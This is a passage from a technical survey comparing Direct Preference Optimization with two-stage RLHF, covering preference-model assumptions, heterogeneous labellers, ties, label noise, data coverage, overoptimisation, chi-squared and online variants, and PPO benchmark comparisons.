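Wills and colleagues also relate the excess loss to contextual preference accuracy (CPA), which is how often the policy gives a labeller's preferred response higher odds than the reference policy does. This is the implicit reward accuracy discussed earlier, with half credit for unchanged odds. CPA falls short of its maximum by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the consistent example this allows a shortfall of up to 15 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because DPO still ranks the responses correctly. They don't treat CPA as a full measure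 of quality, because both responses can lose probability while their odds move the right way.

No one has used triangle-curl to measure how far real preference data depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues leave an estimator to future work, and their theory excludes unanimous preferences, whose log-odds are infinite. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) measures cycles in a related way, giving less weight to those whose weakest comparison is close to 50:50.

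Developers can construct preference data that fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry holds exactly if the preferred response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the dispreferred response comes independently from another, p₋. The reward is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). Pairing a strong model's outputs with a weak model's meets this condition. If the weak model is also the reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy is exactly the strong model. However, the labels then record only which model wrote each response, so even the strong model's worst answers count as preferred.

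### Faults that two-stage RLHF shares

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, as long as the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimum. They use the same substitution as the derivation of DPO, and assume that the models are unrestricted, optimisation is exact and both methods use the same comparisons.

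Inconsistent log-odds are therefore not a reason to prefer RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model over DPO. Neither are disagreement between labellers, ties, random label errors or a wrong formula for choices, because they distort the fitted rewards in both methods. The main problem that affects DPO more than RLHF is that the KL penalty loses its effect when labels are unanimous, since DPO has no separate reward model to underfit.

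### Labellers who want different things

Each labeller's preferences may follow the Bradley-Terry model while the group's do not, because an average of logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that DPO then orders responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random labeller prefers a response to a random alternative from the dataset. This happens because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, and a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents.

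This order can differ from the order of average rewards. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of reader judge short, medium and long summaries.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of its comparisons, more than either of the others. The logistic function compresses the strong preferences of the other two types, so Type 3's mild preference for the medium summary has a relatively large effect on its win rate. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO chooses medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with 2% for the policy that is optimal for the average reward.

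DPO's ranking can also depend on how responses are sampled. In another example, two responses have average rewards of 5 and 4.5 but almost equal Borda counts. Raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the response with the lower average reward above the other. The researchers found a similar reversal in survey data from 5,101 Americans on whether they would consider buying an electric car.

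The Borda result also casts doubt on one of Azar and colleagues' experiments, which used four responses with partly cyclic preferences. They report that at β = 0.1, IPO picked a response that beats every rival 75% of the time, while DPO picked one that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, DPO's choice wins about 50% of its comparisons overall, so at the exact minimum of its loss DPO would rank IPO's choice above its own. The reported difference probably comes from sampling or optimisation. IPO uses the Borda count as its reward, so it doesn't solve the problem of pooled labellers either.

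Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome can be for users on average. They assume that each user assigns responses utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between them according to a Bradley-Terry model, where a parameter k sets how reliably users choose the response with higher utility. At k = 5, a user picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the method's policy.

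If each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2, because very different populations can produce the same data. At k = 5 the exact bound is 2.5, so for any method there are populations where it achieves at most 40% of the best average utility. DPO and RLHF, which are equivalent in this setting, have a distortion of at least about k without a limit on KL divergence. With a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in k, or be unbounded if the two compared responses are not sampled independently. These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower for typical populations.

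Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, so any correction needs information about who made each choice. If each comparison comes with another by the same person, an approximate correction to DPO is possible. If every type of labeller judges every pair, an exact loss exists, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no exact loss of this kind can use the rest. Training a separate reward model for each type can use all the pairs but requires more training. RLHF has an advantage here because it can average those rewards before training the policy.

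*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another approach, by Chidambaram and colleagues, which infers hidden types of labeller and trains a separate policy for each. They also argue that binary choices can provide too little information to tell the types apart, and propose three-way comparisons.

### Ties

Labellers sometimes can't tell which response is better. If they then choose at random, each response wins with probability 50%, and the ideal DPO policy keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities the same as under the reference policy. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this 50% probability, but it has no outcome for "no preference". A dataset with one label per pair therefore records an arbitrary winner, and DPO treats that label as a real preference.

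Many developers discard near-ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested this practice. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy, but also kept the policy closer to the reference. They found the same pattern in summarisation, where a DPO-trained model identified the ties.

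As a repair, they replaced Bradley-Terry with older models that include ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, a response wins only if it is better by enough for the labeller to notice:

p(y wins) = σ(d − α)

Here d is the reward gap and α is the threshold. With α = log 3 ≈ 1.1, equally good responses tie half the time. At a gap of 1, the better response wins 48% of the time, loses 11% and ties 42%. Substituting DPO's implicit rewards for d gives a loss that widens the gap on clear pairs and shrinks it towards zero on tied ones. Training on both kinds of pair with this loss, or a similar one based on Davidson's model, avoided the drop in quality. The ties in these experiments came from automatic scores, so how well the method works with ties declared by people is less clear.

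### Label noise

Bradley-Terry already allows labellers to choose the worse response sometimes, more often when the gap is small. Label noise means further errors that don't depend on the gap, such as misread instructions. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, a true preference of p appears in the data as

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If each preference label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, a 90% preference appears in the data as 74%, and DPO converges to a reward gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. A 60% preference appears as 56%, which gives a gap of 0.24 instead of 0.41. Noise shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so it creates triangle-curl (preference log-odds that don't sum to zero around a cycle of three responses) even where the original preferences had none.

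A common remedy is label smoothing, or conservative DPO, which treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the smoothed loss is still biased. In the example, smoothing shrinks the gap further, to 0.59. Smoothing does solve the problem of unanimous labels, because the gap can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2.

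Chowdhury and colleagues' alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

loss = [(1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε)

L is the ordinary DPO loss, with the preferred response first. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the clean labels, so the gap in the example returns to 2.20. The bound on the policy's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4. Developers also have to know ε or tune it on held-out data. In tests with added noise, robust DPO did better than DPO and label smoothing on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The same correction works for the reward model in RLHF.

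Robust DPO makes overfitting worse when each pair has only one label. In ordinary DPO, the weight on a pair falls to zero as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards widens. In robust DPO it falls only to ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed rate of flipped labels, which is one third at ε = 0.2. The loss on a single pair has no lower limit, so training keeps widening the gap.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset are noisy. Some of that noise may be honest disagreement, which can't be told apart from error when each pair has only one label. Their theory covers DPO, IPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps. If good and bad examples are well separated and the dataset is large, the model still orders almost all new pairs correctly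 at high noise rates. If the examples overlap, accuracy deteriorates at much lower noise rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates an error rate for each pair, instead of assuming the same rate for all of them, and adjusts the loss accordingly.

### An unknown link between reward and choice

Labellers might share one reward function and make no random errors, yet turn reward gaps into choices through some curve other than the logistic function. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. A would then beat C 95.4% of the time under a cumulative normal curve, compared with 94.1% under the logistic. With the normal curve, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to −0.26, whereas with the logistic they add up to 0. A non-zero sum, or triangle-curl, therefore doesn't prove that no reward function exists.

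DPO still ranks responses correctly if each is compared against the same mix of other responses, because a response with a higher reward is preferred more often whenever the probability of being preferred increases with the difference in reward. But it gets the sizes of these differences wrong, and the optimal policy depends on them.

Kallus avoids choosing a curve. If the policy class contains the optimum, a single number for each pair, the gap between the two log ratios under a KL penalty, determines the probability of a choice. Econometricians call this a single-index model, and Kallus proposes three ways to fit one:

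- Profiled preference optimisation finds the best non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy, then picks the policy that makes the observed choices most probable. Its loss can be rough and hard to optimise.
- Orthogonalised preference optimisation estimates the curve by smoothing the observed choices against the gaps. Small errors in the curve have little effect on the policy.
- Ranking preference optimisation uses only the order of the gaps and never estimates a curve.

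Comparisons among three or more responses can determine the reward up to scale. The reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and stretching the scale unevenly would break this equality. Kallus tested the methods on synthetic data and by training Qwen3 on UltraFeedback, and describes these experiments as proofs of concept. The methods still assume a single reward function, so they can't represent cyclic preferences.

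### Methods without a scalar reward

Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward function. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. It can represent cycles because it never has to give either response a score of its own. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats:

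maximise over π the minimum over π′ of p(π ≻ π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each produce a response and the preferred response wins. For the 80% cycle, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C equal probability. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to the game. Because a winning probability can't exceed 1, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy when preferences are unanimous.

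Another argument for the Nash equilibrium is that it reflects a divided population better. In one example, three types of people make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, and their combined preferences form a cycle. Maximising a Bradley-Terry reward selects one response every time, while the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. This contrast partly depends on leaving the KL penalty out of RLHF. The reward gaps are so small that, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, RLHF would choose the top response only about 44% of the time.

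Gölz and colleagues provide a stronger argument for Nash learning. They show that Nash learning has a distortion of about k/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee when each user provides one comparison. This holds with or without a KL limit, and regardless of how developers sample the pairs.

The drawback is that the policy is trained against an opponent that changes during training. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, samples one response from the current policy and another from a mixture of the current and reference policies, then uses the predicted preference between them as the reward for reinforcement learning. This brings back the sampling that DPO avoids. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) develops a simpler method, an online version of IPO that labels pairs from the current policy during training. Munos and colleagues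 note that it approximates the Nash equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that this kind of self-play converges but finds that it may be unstable, and adds a term that keeps each round of training close to the last.

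## What a fixed set of comparisons leaves undetermined

A preference dataset usually contains two responses to each prompt. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of those two, but the trained policy divides probability among all possible responses. Even if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy is unrestricted and training reaches an exact minimum of the loss, that minimum may be one of many, and some of them correspond to policies far worse than the model before training.

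### One unseen response

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and β = 1. Comparing only A with B fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of C. The table shows how much this matters.

| Probability of C | Probabilities of A, B | DPO loss | Expected reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the reference) | 50%, 30% | 0.693 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
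| 5% | 36%, 59% | 0.582 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 30%, 50% | 0.582 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 19%, 31% | 0.582 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 4%, 6% | 0.582 | 0.16 | −1.00 |

The last four policies all have the lowest possible loss. The policy in the second row is the true optimum, while the one in the last row is much worse than the reference. More comparisons of A with B would not help to choose between these four policies. The data don't even show that C is bad. If its reward were 4, the best policy would choose it 75% of the time.

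In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to having far fewer pairs than possible responses, since each pair constrains only one difference between log ratios. They gave a small recurrent network supervised fine-tuning on the preferred sequence of a single pair, then trained it on that pair with DPO, IPO or SLiC. With all three methods, both sequences lost probability and some sequences outside the data gained a substantial share. Likelihood displacement refers to the first part of this shift, the loss of probability by responses in the data.

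The lost probability can also go to a better response, because a network that changes one response's probability changes those of similar responses too. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, illustrate this with three responses that have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy whose scores are weighted sums of the features. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the reference is uniform, β = 1, and labellers compare only the first two responses. Fitting those comparisons gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The second response falls from 33% to 24% even though labellers preferred it to the first, and the third, which is the best but was never labelled, rises from 33% to 67%. Because the comparisons don't include the third response, the fitted policy would be the same if that response were terrible.

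### Where the KL penalty acts

The data also leave C's reward undetermined when a separate reward model is trained only on A and B, but the two methods differ in how a wrong value affects the policy. Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly and scores every response between 0 and 2. RLHF's optimal policy then gives C a probability between 5% and 29%, depending on C's score. The probability can't reach 90% because the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so the penalty rises as the policy produces C more often.

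The DPO loss contains no such average. Its log ratios come only from responses in the dataset, and it doesn't change when C's share rises from 5% to 90%. Under the assumptions above, the KL-regularised optimum always minimises the loss, but with incomplete comparisons other policies minimise it too.

Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. The optimal policy can't score worse than the reference on the RLHF objective, so its penalty, β times the divergence, is at most the reward it gains, which is at most 2R. DPO has no comparable bound, because its implicit reward for an unseen response has no preset range. Developers often clip or normalise a reward model's scores, but with DPO they have no equally direct way to limit the implicit reward of every response the policy might write.

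The bound is loose at the values of β that people use. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, it allows a divergence of 40, which is enough for a policy to generate text that the reference almost never would.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the responses in the data represent those that the trained policy may produce. Song and colleagues assume that the data come from the reference policy and distinguish two conditions:

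- Global coverage with constant C means that no policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability. Since a policy may always give the same response, every response needs a reference probability of at least 1/C.
- Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

They then assume that the learned reward, explicit or implicit, has a mean squared error of ε on responses from the reference. Leaving out constants, each method falls short of the best objective by at most

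C_global √ε for DPO and C_local √ε for RLHF

where C_local applies to policies with a KL divergence of up to 2R/β. C_local is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller. For a language model, C_global is astronomical, because it is at least the number of possible responses.

They also prove that DPO can fail without global coverage. In their counterexample, the reference policy never produces the third of three responses, and DPO's implicit rewards for the other two are slightly too low. If both are 0.1 too low and β = 0.1, the first two responses have only e⁻¹, or 37%, of the probability they should have. The other 63% goes to the third response, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

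In a language model, the third response would have a tiny reference probability instead of zero. At 10⁻³⁰, it would add about 43 to the divergence, which is finite but still far too large. Gopalan and colleagues also object that the counterexample shows only that such a policy exists, not that DPO would ever return it. The guarantee for RLHF also has a weakness. A bound on KL divergence still allows some responses to become exponentially more probable, so C_local may be very large too.

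Full coverage isn't enough for DPO either. In Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example, the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, so C_global is 3, the lowest possible value for three responses. DPO can still make the model worse than before training. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorem because the theorem assumes an accurate implicit reward, which a restricted policy may be unable to represent. Good coverage keeps a small error on the data from growing elsewhere, but it doesn't ensure that the error on the data is small in the first place.

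### Adding the missing penalty

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), samples new responses from the current policy at each step and uses them to measure the KL penalty for diverging from the reference, as RLHF does. It adds this penalty to the DPO loss on stored pairs. The new responses need no labels, and HyPO uses no reward model or critic.

They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the results.

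| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Because HyPO uses no new labels, these gains must come from the penalty. Song and colleagues report that PPO, a reinforcement learning method, had a still higher win rate on this task. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 30.7%, from 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. On MT-Bench, HyPO scored 8.09, about the same as the original model's 8.10, while DPO scored 7.75.

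### Overoptimisation

In RLHF, optimising a policy for a high learned reward eventually makes its responses worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised a policy against this second model, and tracked the gold score.

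DPO never uses a reward model to score new text, so it wasn't obvious that the same would happen. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference.

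The decline often began early. At the looser settings of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from the reference at the same β and got worse almost immediately. IPO kept its policies closer to the reference than the other two losses did, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimisation.

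A formula from Gao and colleagues' work on RLHF also fitted these curves:

win rate ≈ d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the setup. The formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data support a rise followed by a fall more than they support this particular formula.

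Neither the training loss nor implicit reward accuracy had much relation to the win rate at a given model size. Developers therefore can't use them to decide when to stop training, and have to judge generated text instead.

A hump could also come from a model overfitting to superficial features of the data, such as response length, so it doesn't prove that unseen responses are the cause. The smallest model's log ratios followed length much more closely than those of the larger models. But correcting for length changed the shape of the curve without preventing the decline.

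### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong penalty for limited data, even if training applies it exactly. They measure how well the reference covers a particular policy π by

C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where the average is over π's own responses. C(π) is 1 if π equals the reference, and in general it is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence from the earlier table of penalties.

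C(π) limits the average size of the reward error on π's responses. This average equals the average on the reference's responses after weighting each response by π/π_ref. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error on the reference's responses. Penalising C(π) therefore discourages π from favouring responses where the reward may be wrong.

The KL divergence is much less sensitive to this danger. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, the response adds only 0.01 × log(10⁴) ≈ 0.09 to the KL but 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100 to C(π).

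Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL one. By the general formula for other penalties, this replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β φ(u_w) − β φ(u_l) ), where φ(u) = u + log u

Here u is the ratio π_θ/π_ref for the preferred or dispreferred response. The method also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range. The KL term keeps every response's probability above zero, as the correspondence requires.

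If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β). Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β. When R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

In an example from the paper, the reference policy gives a safe response a probability of 50%, two rare responses 0.05% each, and a common bad response the rest. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the bad one 0. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. About 14% of datasets of 1,000 comparisons contain neither rare response, and with those datasets the learner has to guess.

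If the guess is wrong, DPO's policy at β = 0.05 picks the worthless rare response 96% of the time, while χPO's picks the safe response more than 99% of the time. Raising β to about 0.15, the best value for DPO, increases its share of safe responses to 94%. If the guess is right, DPO at β = 0.05 picks the best response 96% of the time. Averaged over both cases, DPO's expected reward at β = 0.05 is about 0.5, much like χPO's, so χPO's advantage is lower risk.

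Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of any chosen policy π′ by at most about

V e^(2R) √(C(π′) log N / n)

where n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of policies in the policy class and V is the largest gap between the implicit rewards of two responses. The bound depends on how well the data cover π′, and not on how well they cover every policy the model could represent. So χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well. Previous analyses of DPO gave bounds that depend on the worst-covered policy.

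The guarantee holds only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy class contains the optimum under the combined penalty. The best β depends on C(π′), which developers don't know. The researchers also prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic.

χPO relies heavily on the limit V. In the three-response example, its loss constrains C's probability no more than DPO's does. A policy that chose C 90% of the time could still fit the comparisons of A with B perfectly. Its implicit rewards for C and A would differ by 8.4, while the true rewards span only 2. A tight V excludes such policies, but clipping the loss does not, because clipping affects only pairs in the data.

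The experiments are small. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the margin of error at the usual settings (first row). χPO mainly protects against a badly chosen β or too much training, which is useful when developers lack the resources to tune either. *SquareχPO* (2025) builds on χPO to protect the privacy of preference data and make training more robust.

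### Online DPO

A more direct answer to unseen responses is to have them labelled. Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset with a loop:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have a reward model, another language model or a person choose the better response in each pair.
3. Take a gradient step on the DPO loss, treating the sampled responses as fixed data.
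4. Discard the pairs and repeat with the updated policy.

Iterative DPO is a slower version that generates and labels a large batch, trains on it for a while, and then generates the next.

For the policy that chose C 90% of the time, about 18% of sampled pairs contain C and one other response. Its implicit rewards predict that C beats A 98% of the time, but labellers prefer A 73% of the time, so the loss on pairs of A and C is high and training quickly lowers C's probability. The loop corrects mistakes about responses that the policy often produces, but not about those it almost never produces. These uncorrected mistakes do harm only when the rare response is good. For example, an excellent response with a probability of one in a billion will probably never be sampled.

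The choice of pairs also affects what online DPO optimises. Shi and colleagues show that its gradient approximates that of the KL-regularised objective if some pairs are sampled from the current policy and others take one response from each of two altered versions of it, one moved further from the reference policy and the other moved closer. The approximation is good only when the implicit reward is already fairly accurate. Otherwise, training may converge slowly or even diverge.

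Online DPO loses much of DPO's computational advantage. It has to generate text during training, which took most of the time in the PPO setup that Santacroce and colleagues measured. Developers also can't compute the reference policy's log-probabilities in advance, because the responses don't exist yet. If a reward model labels the responses, the system runs three models, one fewer than PPO. Using a reward model also brings back ordinary overoptimisation, because the model was trained on older responses.

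### Online and offline training with the same loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using IPO's loss for both, so that only the source of the pairs differed. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabelled four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Offline training used these labels directly. Online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled pairs from the current policy. The policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters, and the gold model judged the results.

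Both methods overoptimised, but online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Offline training had one advantage in the comparison, because the researchers tried several settings for it and only one for online training.

This advantage is puzzling, because both methods start from the same labels. The preference model can't contain more information about the gold model's preferences than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none.

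Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better only because its responses are more varied. They saved every pair from an online run and used the same pairs for offline training. Training on them in their original order repeats the online run exactly, but shuffling them removed most of the advantage, except on the chat dataset. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need to come from a recent version of the policy, though not necessarily the latest.

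Better responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. Offline training on pairs of responses from the final online policy improved only slightly on the supervised model, even though those responses were much better than the ones in the original data. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model, which is the starting point for training.

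With larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between offline and online training narrowed, but only slowly. It narrowed faster for shuffled online data on two of the three datasets in this test.

### Why online training does better

The shuffling experiment tests a different idea of coverage from the one in Song and colleagues' theorem, so it is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems. The shuffled data cover the responses that the online policy produced during training. An offline policy trained on the same pairs in another order can drift towards different responses, which the data may not cover. HyPO's results suggest that controlling this drift accounts for part of the gap.

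The dispreferred responses may matter more. In online training, the current model generates them, so lowering their probability corrects a mistake it still makes. In a fixed dataset, many are responses the model has already stopped producing, and lowering their probability further can shift probability to other responses in unpredictable ways.

One of Tang and colleagues' experiments fits this account well. They replaced IPO with a loss that trains the model only to imitate the preferred response in each pair. With this loss, training on shuffled online data did about as well as online training. The order of the pairs therefore mattered much more when the loss also pushed down the probability of dispreferred responses. They also found that the preferred responses in the original dataset lost the most probability under offline training. These results don't isolate the effect of the dispreferred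 responses, because the two losses differ in other ways too.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, propose that judging is easier than generating. They first prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards, online and offline training have the same optima under exact optimisation, however few responses the data cover. The apparent conflict with Song and colleagues comes from their assumption that the reward model has a bounded range, which DPO's implicit reward lacks. Without that bound, a reward model's estimate for an unseen response can be as inaccurate as DPO's.

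If the optima are the same, RLHF's advantage over DPO must come from how training finds them with limited data. For many tasks, a simple rule is enough to identify a good response, while a policy that produces one is much more complicated. Swamy and colleagues argue that the first stage of RLHF finds a simple rule that explains the comparisons, so the second stage has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rules, a far smaller set than the one DPO searches. This could help even when the reward model and the policy use the same network.

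They tested rival explanations on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the DPO loss for both online and offline training. They found evidence that the gap isn't fully explained by better regularisation, by a computational benefit of sampling from the current policy, or by the wider range of data that a reward model can use. They allow that each may contribute, but favour their own account because they found the least evidence against it.

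Tang and colleagues' measurements also support this. Their preference models classified 70–90% of training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size reached about 70% at best. However, the preference models had the advantage of reading both responses together. The offline policies classified pairs better than the online policies did, but wrote worse responses.

Razin and colleagues' route-finding puzzle, where the model could recognise valid routes but not produce one, is an extreme case of the same gap between judging and generating. Online training uses judgement to improve generation by rewarding good samples, so it too would have had little to reward until the model produced its first valid route.

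## How DPO is used and how it compares with reinforcement learning

The theory explains when DPO and reinforcement learning should give the same result, but not which produces better models from ordinary data on a limited budget. DPO did better in the first experiments, but reinforcement learning did better in later ones with better-tuned PPO. Some developers of open models now use both, one after the other.

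### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure reward and KL divergence directly. They plotted reward against divergence every 100 steps across 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. No policy can earn more than the exact optimum for the true reward at the same divergence, so PPO trained on that reward must have failed to reach the optimum.

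The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. When both models always chose the most probable token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time. When the models sampled more randomly, PPO's performance could fall to the level of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

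Human raters compared the two models' summaries and preferred DPO's 58% of the time. This lead was small enough that GPT-4's instructions could reverse it. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when it didn't.

For the third task, dialogue, the researchers tried a public PPO-trained model as a baseline but found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat an untuned Pythia 2.8B. They instead compared DPO with using a reward model to pick the best of 128 sampled answers, and DPO did about as well or better.

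### Comparisons with better-tuned PPO

A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO led academic benchmarks when the best-known chat assistants used PPO. They found that three details of PPO made a large difference to its performance. The first is advantage normalisation, which rescales the estimates of how much better or worse each result was than expected. The second is larger batches, which make each update less noisy. The third is a reference policy that slowly follows the trained policy instead of staying fixed.

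The table shows the results for Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. Each figure is the percentage of problems that the model solved when it could submit five programs. The last three rows add one change at a time.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
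| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO did better than basic PPO but worse than the improved versions of PPO. One of those improvements, the moving reference, changes the objective because the KL penalty no longer measures distance from a fixed model, but PPO was already ahead without the moving reference.

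On the harder CodeContests problems, the model trained with PPO solved 22.4%, compared with 15.2% for supervised fine-tuning, 3.2% for iterative DPO and none for ordinary DPO. The ordinary DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that its training had failed completely. The difference was much smaller in dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

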